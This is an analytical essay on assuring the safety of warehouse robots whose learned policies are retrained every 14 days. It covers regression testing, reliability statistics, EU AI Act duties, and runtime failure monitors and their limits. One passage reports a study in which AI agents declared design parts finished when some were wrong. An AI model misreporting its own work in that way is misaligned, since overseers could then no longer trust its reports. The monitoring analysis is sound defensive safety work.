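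The best counter-evidence is in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). VLAs learned ten tasks in sequence, with stored examples of earlier tasks mixed into each round of training. As the models learned later tasks with 20% of the old data, success on earlier ones fell by an average of 2.7 points for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and rose by 1.6 for π0. It fell by 13 to 25 points for small policies trained from scratch.

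A developer can largely avoid forgetting by keeping the old data and training on it again. Without the stored examples, π0 lost 70 points on one group of tasks and GR00T lost 75. With only 2% of the old data, the losses were around 10 to 20 points. But even when the average loss is near zero, some tasks can have got worse while others improved. A developer can also replay only what someone has recorded. If no robot has yet met a leaking case of ammonia, the stored data will not preserve the way the old version would have responded to one.

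### "The regression suite passed"

A regression suite is a set of cases that the developer reruns on every new version to find regressions, which are cases that an earlier version handled and the new one fails. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for Britain's defence research laboratory, expect developers to run such a suite after any retraining.

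Passing a regression suite is evidence that a new version has not become worse, and releasing without one can reduce performance. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately released worsened modules into a simulated robot system. Without a check before release, these modules reduced the system's reward by 14.5% on average, and recovery usually took another round of training. With the check, performance did not drop. The faults were calibrated so that the check would almost certainly catch them, so the experiment shows how much a regression can reduce performance, but not how many regressions a suite would find.

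A suite can miss a regression because it doesn't include the tasks that fail. Suppose an update introduces a failure that affects one task in 1,000. There is a 61% chance that 500 randomly chosen picks include no such task, but the warehouse robots would encounter about 280 such tasks before the next update.

Scores also vary when nothing has changed. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu scored the same weights four times, on 210 attempts each time, and got results from 54.8% to 62.9%. That variation could easily hide a real loss of five points. Summaries can hide losses too. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on testing learned world models, gives the example of a test that passes in three of four configurations both before and after an update. Its overall classification stays the same even if one configuration has started to fail and another has started to pass.

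Even a full retest can give the wrong answer. Qin and colleagues compared full retests of 48 updates with a more precise reference result, and the two agreed on only 75% of the updates. The results differed partly because the reference counted any update that was not strictly better as a regression, while the retest tolerated a loss of five points.

An update can pass the checks that Zhang and colleagues used even if it makes a rarely used skill worse. The checks compare the candidate's overall task success with the current policy's and review the skills that the update was meant to improve. They cover other skills only if those were previously approved and come up often enough during the trial period. On three tasks that the original VLA could already do alone, the system with checks ended up at 80.0%, against 89.3% for the system that never retrained. Two of those three tasks had received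 approved updates. The two systems had also built up different written notes about how to do the tasks, so the new weights may not be responsible for the difference, but approval did not guarantee an improvement.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that developers may not be able to determine the full effect of changing a learned component. They suggest a phased release, in which a few robots run the new version first. This limits the damage from a bad update, but for a while two versions work in the same warehouse aisles, and someone has to check that they are safe together. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that not updating can be riskier, for example when the current version has a critical flaw.

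### "The guardrail did not change"

A stronger objection is that a guardrail can make old evidence relevant to a new policy. If a limit in the motor controller keeps a robot's arm below walking pace whatever the policy outputs, tests of that limit remain valid after the policy changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. If simple, conventional safety systems prevent most accidents, the accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned driving software changes.

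A new policy changes which failures the safety system has to deal with. Many guardrails catch some dangerous commands and miss others. Suppose a warehouse robot's old policy issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the guardrail stops 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 hours. The new policy issues dangerous commands half as often, but they are of a less familiar kind, and the guardrail stops only 90%. Now one gets through every 20,000 hours, which is five times as often, even though the policy issues fewer dangerous commands and the guardrail has not changed. The update may also make the runtime monitor less reliable if the monitor learned what counts as normal behaviour from the old policy.

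### 28,000 hours out of 300,000

Fourteen days is long enough to measure common failures, but rare and serious ones are harder to measure. If the robots drop one case in 1,000, a version's 280,000 tasks will produce about 280 drops, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12%.

Suppose serious failures occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e<sup>−*λn*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *λ* at which this chance is 5%:

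e<sup>−*λn*</sup> = 0.05, so *λ* = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, because at any higher rate the robots would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in that time. At 2,000 hours a day, the warehouse needs 150 days. Each version gets only 28,000 hours, which can show that the rate is below about 1 in 9,300 hours, or 11 times the target.

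Two weeks without a failure therefore rules out only very bad versions. A version that fails once in 10,000 hours has a 6% chance of running for 14 days without a failure. One that fails once in 30,000 hours, more than three times the limit, has a 39% chance. Even a version that exactly meets the limit has a 24% chance of failing at least once in that time. After one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the warehouse would need 237 days.

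With a larger fleet of 1,071 robots, the developer could collect 300,000 hours in 14 days. But the evidence would be complete only on the day the version was replaced, and all of the robots would have been running an unproven version until then. Updating every 150 days instead would leave known faults in place for months.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely to hold for robots that share a policy. Hours of operation without a failure before a supplier changes its packaging are weak evidence of how the robots will perform afterwards.

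### Using belief as well as hours

The 3/*n* rule does not use anything the developer knew before the robots started work, but Bayesian inference can. The assessor states a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the observed hours. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible rate.

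*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that this worst-case prior is not what the assessor believes. It may put all the probability on just two or three failure rates. They also warn that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

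Suppose the warehouse's assessor is 90% confident, before deployment, that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10 million hours, which is 100 times better than required. The worst prior consistent with this puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10 million. It puts the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 100,000, because clean hours take longest to rule out an unacceptable rate that is barely unacceptable. After *n* hours without a failure, the confidence that the robots meet the limit is

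*C* = 0.9e<sup>−*n*/10,000,000</sup> / (0.9e<sup>−*n*/10,000,000</sup> + 0.1e<sup>−*n*/100,000</sup>).

This reaches 95% after about 75,500 hours, which takes 38 days instead of 150. After 14 days it reaches only 92%, most of which comes from the original 90%.

Zhao and colleagues did the same calculation for fatal car accidents. Under the 3/*n* rule, a self-driving car needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as a human driver. It needs 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that it is 100 times safer than a human driver, and 476 million with only 10% confidence, so the method can be stricter than the 3/*n* rule.

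### Carrying evidence across an update

To use the old version's record, the assessor needs a belief that connects the two versions, usually that the new one is "no worse than the existing system". Let *X* be the old version's failure rate and *Y* the new one's. The assessor states a confidence *φ* that *Y* ≤ *X*, and the method again finds the worst prior consistent with that confidence. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) studied this problem for software whose replacement is believed to be better, and Zhao and colleagues did the analysis for self-driving cars.

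The table below gives their figures for cars whose previous version drove 69 million miles without a fatality. The last column applies their formula to the warehouse system, whose previous version worked for 28,000 hours without a serious failure.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed (cars) | Further clean hours needed (warehouse) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 47,500 (24 days) |
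| 99% | 19 million | 61,000 (31 days) |
| 80% | 170 million | 203,000 (102 days) |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, every old mile counts in full. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the testing required. At 80% confidence, the new car needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor thinks it is probably at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues explain that the calculation for the old car used a strong belief about its safety, while the calculation for the new car uses only the weaker belief that it is no worse. If the assessor's confidence, *φ*, is below 100%, a very long clean record can even increase the new testing required, because it suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which makes it easier for the new one to be worse.

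None of the warehouse figures fits into the 14 days between updates, and the 99% chance that an update is no worse would be hard to justify. The rule of three applies to updates as well as hours, so showing from experience that fewer than 1% of updates make the robots worse would take about 300 consecutive updates that don't, or eleven and a half years at one a fortnight. Even if each of a year's 26 updates independently has a 99% chance of being no worse, there is only a 77% chance that none of them makes the robots worse.

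The newest worked example avoids this difficulty by keeping the software fixed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, University of Warwick, August 2026) considers one autonomous vehicle in one city as winter turns to summer. The aim is to show that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 traffic scenarios. For each season, the assessor starts with 80% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the rate is no higher in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

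With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Roughly eight old winter scenarios therefore add as much confidence as one new summer scenario. This ratio rises as winter evidence accumulates, because the gain in confidence levels off.

An assessor can support the 90% in this example with weather records and traffic counts. No comparable evidence exists for a retrained network, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. They criticise the usual practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding all of it.

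There is a serious case for discarding evidence from before an update when it concerns learned components, because engineers can't trace what a retraining has affected, exchanging one module can lower performance by 59 points, and the value of *φ* is close to a guess. I think this is right for predicting how a new policy will behave in rare situations, as long as nobody has a tested way to set *φ*. But discarding the evidence for the whole robot goes too far. In the 96-robot fleet described earlier, 28 of the 30 fault incidents began with a computing or hardware fault. The hours that a motor or a network switch has run without trouble still count after an update, as long as the new policy does not use it much harder.

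### Testing the upgrade itself

The benchmarks in the previous section test one version at a time. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which part of a robot's software changes during a task. In 25 simulated household cases, the test upgrades one of the robot's capabilities, changes its permissions or withdraws it. The robot's planner should detect the change, check its plan against the new permissions, and then continue or refuse.

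| Planner | Upgrades noticed | Permission violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks actions by how feasible they seem | 68% | 28% | 100% |
| Pursues the task only | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Pursues the task, with added checks | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Writes its own control code | 40% | 47% | 100% |

The planner with added checks scored lowest of the four on task completion, but it was the only one that never broke the new permissions. It scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan after an upgrade, and the others scored zero.

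The benchmark measures upgrade safety narrowly. Two of the planners are simplified imitations of published systems, and the researchers wrote the permission rules that determine the right answers. More importantly, it tests whether the rest of the robot detects a change in version or permissions, so a new policy with the same permissions as before would pass even if it gripped shrink-wrapped jars too weakly.

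### What EU law counts as a new system

The European Union's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on sale. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

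A developer might therefore describe its fortnightly retraining in the first assessment and avoid repeating the assessment 26 times a year. But the regressions described above were unplanned effects of planned updates. Setting limits in advance on how far performance may change helps only if the developer can detect when a version breaches them, and 14 days is too short to detect rare failures.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life to check that the system still complies. Whether a robot is high-risk depends on what it is for and which product-safety laws apply to it, so Qin and colleagues are too broad when they say the Act classifies autonomous robots as high-risk.

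These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. At one version every 14 days, the warehouse will install about 43 more versions before the later date.

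## How runtime monitors raise alarms

No version of the warehouse robots runs long enough for the developer to measure its rare failures, so the developer also needs runtime monitors to raise alarms as failures develop. A guardrail then has to respond to each alarm, for example by slowing the arm, stopping it or calling an operator. Even a correct alarm is useless if it comes after the robot has dropped the jars, or if the guardrail has no safe response.

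*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical support and purely empirical results. The monitors described here have at most statistical support, which depends on an assumption that a working warehouse often violates.

Each monitor computes a score *s*<sub>t</sub> at every step *t* and raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold *h*. The score should be higher when the robot is in trouble.

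### What the score measures

Many VLAs plan in *chunks*. For example, a policy might output 20 actions, and the robot carries out the first 10 before the policy plans again from new images. The 10 unused actions cover the same time steps as the first 10 in the new chunk, so a monitor can compare the two plans. If the old plan reaches around the left of an obstacle and the new plan reaches around the right, the policy may no longer be following the task.

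Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, divide the average gap between the two plans by the speed of the planned movement, because a disagreement of one centimetre matters more when the arm is moving slowly and precisely. They then smooth the result by adding 90% of the previous score to 10% of the new measurement. Successful robots also change their plans occasionally, and smoothing prevents a single change from raising an alarm, but it also delays alarms about real failures. Older methods draw many alternative plans at each step and compare their spread. With 32 plans per step, these methods were too slow to run live, so Seligmann and colleagues could test them only on recordings.

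A robot can also fail while its plans agree. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found that the VLA π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp with nearly identical plans, while a related model, π0-FAST, tends to swing its arm about. They trained a detector using only plan disagreement and the size of the movements as a guide to failure. It scored a failing moment above a normal one 71% to 74% of the time for π0-FAST but only 34% to 42% of the time for π0, where chance is 50%. The same signal can therefore indicate failure in one policy and normal operation in another.

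Another kind of score measures how unfamiliar the situation is. Just before a policy outputs an action, its last hidden layer contains a list of numbers, *f*. Engineers run the training data through the policy and record the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of these numbers. During operation, Seligmann and colleagues' second monitor computes

*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − *μ*),

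the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which treats a deviation as large if it is large compared with the usual variation in that direction. A new kind of shrink-wrap could produce a high score even if the robot grips it perfectly well, and a robot can drop a box that looks like every other box.

A *probe* is a small classifier, trained on labelled successes and failures, that reads the policy's hidden layers. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a probe called VLA-TuG. It reads 6,144 numbers each time the policy plans and retains information from earlier readings in the run. It takes 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

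Researchers disagree about how to label a probe's training data. An earlier probe, SAFE, labels every step of a failed run as a failure. Ma and colleagues object that the robot is often still behaving normally in the opening seconds, so they label a failed run only from the moment the robot starts to go wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues label everything up to the failure and discard what follows, because a probe trained on the aftermath learns what a dropped jar looks like rather than what happens before the drop. In their largest simulated benchmark, other labelling schemes reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average. Ma and colleagues test whether a score identifies the moments when the robot is failing, while Podolinsky and colleagues test whether an alarm comes before the failure, as a guardrail needs it to if it is to prevent the drop.

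The developer could also have a second model watch the video and judge whether the task is going well. This model can compare the scene with the instruction, so it might notice a robot neatly packing the wrong case. Ma and colleagues point out that it can usually recognise a failure only once the consequences are visible, and that running a large model at every step takes a lot of computation. Seligmann and colleagues still suggest adding such a model, because their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

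The experiments below mostly count a run as a failure when the robot does not complete its task. A monitor trained on these labels would classify a run as a success even if the robot completed the task unsafely, for example by shelving bleach under ammonia.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, *α*. In its simplest form, engineers take *n* successful runs that they did not use to train the monitor and note the highest score in each. They sort these *n* maxima and set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest, where

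*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 99 successful runs and *α* = 5%, *k* is 95. If the robot's next successful run is like the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

This argument does not depend on how good the monitor is. A monitor that produced random numbers would have the same guarantee, because the guarantee applies only to successful runs and does not cover how many failures the monitor catches.

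The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. The threshold from any one set will be a little too high or too low, and the true false-alarm rate has a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. When Podolinsky and colleagues set thresholds this way for several values of *α*, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in only 57% to 71% of their experiments, even on familiar tasks.

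Small calibration sets make this worse. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successful runs, so *k* is 20 and the threshold is the highest score in the set. One odd run can push the threshold so high that the monitor hardly ever responds. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee 5%.

Deployment breaks the assumption of *exchangeability*, that the calibration runs and the new run were equally likely to have come in any order. It fails when a supplier changes its packaging, the lights are dimmer on the night shift, or someone leaves a trolley in the aisle. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations, a threshold set for 20% false alarms flagged 19% of successful runs on familiar tasks and 37% on unfamiliar ones.

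In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to make the calibration runs more like deployment by adding clutter or distracting objects to a scene, or rewording the instruction, and having the robot repeat the task. They use these runs both to train a SAFE-style probe and to set its threshold. This generally improved detection, but in simulation, pooling every kind of variation generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. They say that their method does not restore the guarantee. It helps if the engineers vary the right things, but those at the warehouse may not have thought to include shrink-wrap.

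### A bound on missed failures as well

VLA-TuG's threshold has to meet two targets. The monitor may raise an alarm in at most a share *α* of successful runs, and it must raise one by the moment of failure in at least a share *β* of failed runs. Setting the threshold therefore requires both successful and failed runs. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, the method counts the false alarms and the late or missing alarms in the calibration set, then calculates how likely counts this low would be if the threshold violated either target. It accepts a threshold only if this probability is very small. With at least 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets on runs like those in the calibration set. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

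Podolinsky and colleagues tested this on 14 simulated splits of their data, each with some tasks held back. The table gives the results on the held-back tasks, averaged over the splits for which the method found a threshold.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Splits with a threshold | Actual false alarms | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none possible | 0 of 14 | – | – |
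| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 16% | 37% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 25% | 51% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 59% | 78% |

In the main reported result, the bounds on unseen tasks held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% represents six of the seven splits for which the method produced a threshold, and excludes the other seven, for which it produced none. The 21% excludes several better baseline results. With a 10% target, the simple conformal threshold stayed within its limit in half the splits, while the new method produced no threshold. A conformal threshold that varies over time stayed within its limit in 29% and 36% of splits at the two strictest targets.

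Some of the method's advantage comes from raising fewer alarms. At the 20% target, the simple conformal threshold produced more than twice as many false alarms on unseen tasks (37%), but it also caught 62% of failures in time, compared with 37% for the method. The more useful advance is that the method can decline to set a threshold when it cannot meet its targets, whereas ordinary conformal calibration gives one either way. A developer who learns before release that a monitor cannot meet its targets can limit the robots' speed or keep them away from glass.

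### Results on real robots

FailureSpot has been tested only in simulation. With its best threshold, the average alarm time was slightly earlier than the average time at which the robot went astray, but these averages do not show how many individual alarms were early. Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented FailureSpot, which has no public code, and got much weaker results with different policies and tasks.

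Seligmann and colleagues ran the broadest real-world test, with two VLAs on six tasks such as stacking blocks and putting cubes in a drawer. Their monitor raises an alarm if either the plan disagreement or the distance from familiar inputs exceeds its threshold. With each threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught every failure of one VLA in a toy kitchen but only 33% of the other's failures on a task that depended on the spoken or written instruction. Combining the signals helped in the kitchen, where distance caught 1% of the second VLA's failures and plan disagreement caught 89%. But the two signals together can raise false alarms in 10% of successful runs, and on the drawer task the combination flagged 33% of one VLA's successes.

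Their timing results imply that the average alarm came between about 30% and 70% of the way through a failed run, depending on the task and the VLA, if a missed failure counts as an alarm at the end. They did not mark the moment of failure, because a robot that misses a grasp may try again, so an alarm halfway through the run could come before or after the failure.

In VLA-TuG's real-robot test, a Gemini model labelled the time of each failure from the videos. A robot arm made 399 attempts across eight tabletop tasks and failed 254 times. On tasks it had not seen, VLA-TuG's probe caught 25.8% of failures in time, averaged over thresholds with false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, and SAFE caught 25.1%. A monitor that picked runs at random as they started would catch 20%, so neither probe was much better than chance. Moving the labelled failure times one second later put SAFE ahead. Each calibration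 set had only 12 to 14 successful runs, too few to establish bounds like those in the table. The team also showed the probe pausing a robot so that a correction could rescue the task, but did not measure how often this works.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFECAST on a real Franka arm. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over settings that allow from 10% to 90% false alarms. Their varied runs raised the average from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. The improved monitor for π0 still scored below that because it missed so many failures. At the 10% setting, which is closer to what a warehouse could tolerate, it scored 0.30.

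An alarm can be late even when the probe is fast. VLA-TuG updates its score only when the policy plans, which was every 0.12 seconds on the real arm and every 0.4 seconds in the main simulation. At the slower rate, a jar that slips just after one update falls almost to the floor before the next.

### 90 real alarms and 995 false ones

Suppose the warehouse now has a much better version, which fails on one task in 200. Its monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful tasks, which is better than almost anything in the experiments above. On a normal day of 20,000 tasks, the results are:

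| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Task succeeds | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 alarms, about 8%, are for real failures. The operators receive 54 alarms an hour, of which four or five are real.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If *π* is the share of tasks that fail, the share of alarms that are real is

*π* × (detection rate) / [*π* × (detection rate) + (1 − *π*) × (false-alarm rate)].

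The robots' failure rate matters as much as the quality of the monitor, so the monitor appears to get worse as the robots improve. The same monitor would have been right 88% of the time with the earlier version, which failed on 28% of its tasks.

Published figures need the same adjustment. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a lower bound of 58% to 71% on the share of VLA-TuG's alarms that are real, but more than half the runs in their calibration sets were failures. With the same targets that gave 71% (at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection), the bound for the warehouse, where failures are much rarer, would be 0.9%.

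For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than 90 of the 19,900 successful tasks, or 0.45%, and still catch 90% of the failures. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires at least 221 successful runs, which the warehouse produces in under 15 minutes. But a threshold high enough to exclude nearly every successful run will probably also exclude many failures.

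### False stops and missed failures

A monitor can be worth having even if 92% of its alarms are false. The warehouse gets 11 false alarms for every failure caught, so the monitor is worth having if catching a failure saves more than 11 times what a false alarm costs. If only half the real alarms come in time to prevent the damage, each prevented failure must save more than 22 times that cost.

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the guardrail's response. If the robot pauses for two minutes and then continues by itself, 995 false alarms take 33 of the fleet's 2,000 robot-hours, or less than 2%. If each alarm instead takes two minutes of an operator's time, the false ones use 33 hours of work a day, or more than four full shifts. Operators who find that 11 alarms in 12 are false may also start to dismiss them without looking.

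Different alarms can warrant different responses. A moderately high score could make the robot slow down and replan, while only a very high one would stop it and call someone. The developer could also accept far more false stops when a person is within reach than when the robot is moving a case of paper towels with nobody nearby. Robots that fall when they stop need a different response.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong destination, which could help a guardrail choose a response. On unseen simulated tasks, the correct type was among its three best guesses 56% to 60% of the time, with all types weighted equally. Always naming the three most common types would have achieved 39% to 43%. The predictions may be accurate enough to choose between two responses that take little time or effort, but they are too unreliable to decide whether a robot can safely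 continue.

False alarms will come in clusters because all 100 robots use the same monitor. If a harmless new wrapping arrives on 20% of the goods and the monitor treats it as a sign of failure, the operators will get about 4,000 extra alarms that day. Raising the threshold for everything would reduce these alarms but also hide failures unrelated to the wrapping. Investigating the wrapping alarms separately is slower, but it may also lead engineers to rare cases worth testing.

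### Recalibrating after an update

A probe learns what particular patterns in one policy's hidden layers mean. Retraining the policy changes its weights, so the same jar in the same gripper can produce different hidden-layer values, and the probe may misread them. Even if the probe still ranks situations correctly, its scores may all shift up or down, making the old threshold wrong. SAFECAST's experiments avoid this problem by keeping the policy frozen throughout.

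Training and calibrating a monitor takes little computing. Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG in 6.8 seconds, set its threshold in under two milliseconds, and paid about one cent per failed run for labels. Collecting the runs is harder. Each of their main calibration sets contained 92 to 120 failures, which the improved warehouse fleet would take about a day to produce. Their training sets were 6.5 times as large, which suggests 600 to 800 failures, or six to eight days of collection. A new probe trained on the same scale would be ready about halfway through the version's 14 days, and until then the robots would run with an unvalidated monitor. A cautious release to five robots would yield only five failures a day.

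Engineers could save time by feeding old recordings into the new policy and reading its hidden layers. This gives the probe the right kind of input, but the labels come from runs the old policy controlled, and the new one might have gripped the case differently and succeeded. Engineers could also provoke failures in a test area, as SAFECAST's varied runs partly do, but then the calibration runs would no longer resemble ordinary work.

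Monitors that learn only from normal behaviour are easier to update. To update Seligmann and colleagues' distance score, engineers run the training data through the new policy once, which took 60 to 67 minutes, and then compute the statistics, which took another three. Plan disagreement needs no retraining because it uses only the actions. Both still need new thresholds from successful runs of the new version, since a policy that moves more smoothly or replans more often will have different normal scores. I would keep at least one monitor of this kind running through every update, even if a probe performs better once it has enough data.

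An outdated monitor is much easier to notice when it raises too many alarms than when it misses failures. The warehouse expects about 50 false alarms an hour, so 100 an hour would stand out before the end of the first shift. But if the monitor's detection rate fell from 90% to 45%, the daily total would drop only from 1,085 alarms to 1,040, which is within normal daily variation. A larger drop could be mistaken for an improvement in the policy. To tell the difference, engineers have to check tasks that raised no alarm, using whatever the robots recorded.

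## What runtime logs can prove

A log records what a robot's software estimated and decided, but checking whether the estimates were true requires evidence from outside the software. For example, the log of the robot that shelved bleach under leaking ammonia lists the task as completed.

A system's own report of success is weak evidence. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested AI agents that build parts in design software. When the agents could declare a part finished without seeing measurements of its final shape, 22 of 120 valid-looking parts were wrong. In two setups that provided the measurements, 5 of 126 and 4 of 89 were wrong. In a warehouse, the equivalent might be a scale under the shelf or a camera that the policy does not use.

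Automatic checks can be wrong too, as Jiang found in VLA-Arena. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits such checks against the judgment of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene to decide whether the simulated robot did its task.

### What a usable record contains

To reconstruct a decision, an engineer needs the policy version, the sensor input, the proposed action, the constraints in force, the monitor's output, the guardrail's decision, any fallback and the outcome. Omitting one item can make the rest misleading. Hours from two different policies end up in the same total if the log omits the version, and a policy that the guardrail constantly corrects looks as good as one that never needs correcting if the proposed action is missing.

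*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) puts forward a standard nine-field record, the *authorization event*, for each physical action that a model proposes. The paper is a literature review by the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field, and does not test the schema. Its example is a robot told to move to a pallet in a warehouse aisle. The table below fills in the nine fields for that robot, using some invented values.

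| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation context | Camera and distance readings, with times |
| Proposed action | Drive down the aisle at 1.2 m/s |
| State estimate | Nearest obstacle 2 m ahead |
| State-validity evidence | Map 40 seconds old; a pallet blocks part of the view |
| Active constraints | Clearance must exceed the stopping distance, 0.95 m |
| Authorization decision | Authorize |
| Fallback or modification | None |
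| Timing evidence | Times of proposal, decision and movement |
| Audit trace | Versions, constraint numbers, reason code |

The stopping distance combines a reaction delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m.

In Or's example, the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clearance because its view is blocked, so the guardrail should have stopped the movement. The 2 m figure came from an out-of-date map. Even if all nine entries accurately record what the software did, the robot would still have driven too fast towards whatever was behind the pallet.

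The only warning is in the state-validity field, which many ordinary logs would leave out, but the schema has no field for the outcome. Proposed measures of guardrail quality, such as the share of invalid actions that the guardrail interrupts, assume that somebody has already labelled every action as valid or invalid. Those labels are available in a simulator but not in a warehouse.

Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* comes closer to recording the outcome, because it recommends preserving the command sent to the motors and the system's response. It also recommends recording near misses, which reveal hazards before anyone is hurt. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), which concerns software agents, adds that replaying a decision under different conditions requires the settings that control randomness and enough detail about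 the environment to recreate it. A robot's log can include those settings but never enough detail to recreate the robot's environment completely.

### What would have happened without the stop

Suppose a guardrail stops a robot because the monitor flags the jars as slipping, and the jars survive. Their survival does not show that the stop was needed, because the grip may have been firm all along. The warehouse's 90 real alarms and 995 false ones would look alike in the log if the guardrail acted on all of them in time.

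*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a way to label such decisions. In its example, a self-driving car's monitor either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The assessor specifies in advance that intervention is right if continuing would have broken a stated safety condition. When the monitor allows the movement, later recordings usually show whether that was right, which gives a *factual* label. When it intervenes, the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened from data recorded beforehand, which gives a *counterfactual* label. Three rows from the paper's synthetic log show the difference.

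| Speed | Distance to object | Closing speed | Monitor's decision | Right decision | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9 m/s | 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | Intervene | Intervene | Counterfactual | Correct |
| 14.8 m/s | 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | Intervene | Allow | Counterfactual | False alarm |
| 14.5 m/s | 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | Allow | Intervene | Factual | Missed failure |

In the first two rows, the car is about 3.1 seconds from contact, yet one intervention counts as correct and the other as a false alarm. A real record would contain more than these three numbers, but the classification would still depend entirely on the reconstruction. A reconstruction that predicts collisions too readily will make false alarms look like rescues, while the number of missed failures, which people can observe, will stay the same.

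In a simulator, researchers can compare different responses from the same moment. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy every few steps, then restored each saved state and tried different responses, 128,340 times in all. One VLA failed 66 times on the harder set of tasks. Only 14 of those failures included a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Adding a simple recovery routine, in which the robot freezes, releases the object if necessary and backs away, raised the number to 34. With deliberately weakened policies, the same routine reduced the number of recoverable failures. An alarm's usefulness therefore depends on the response it triggers, which is a good reason to log that response as well as the alarm.

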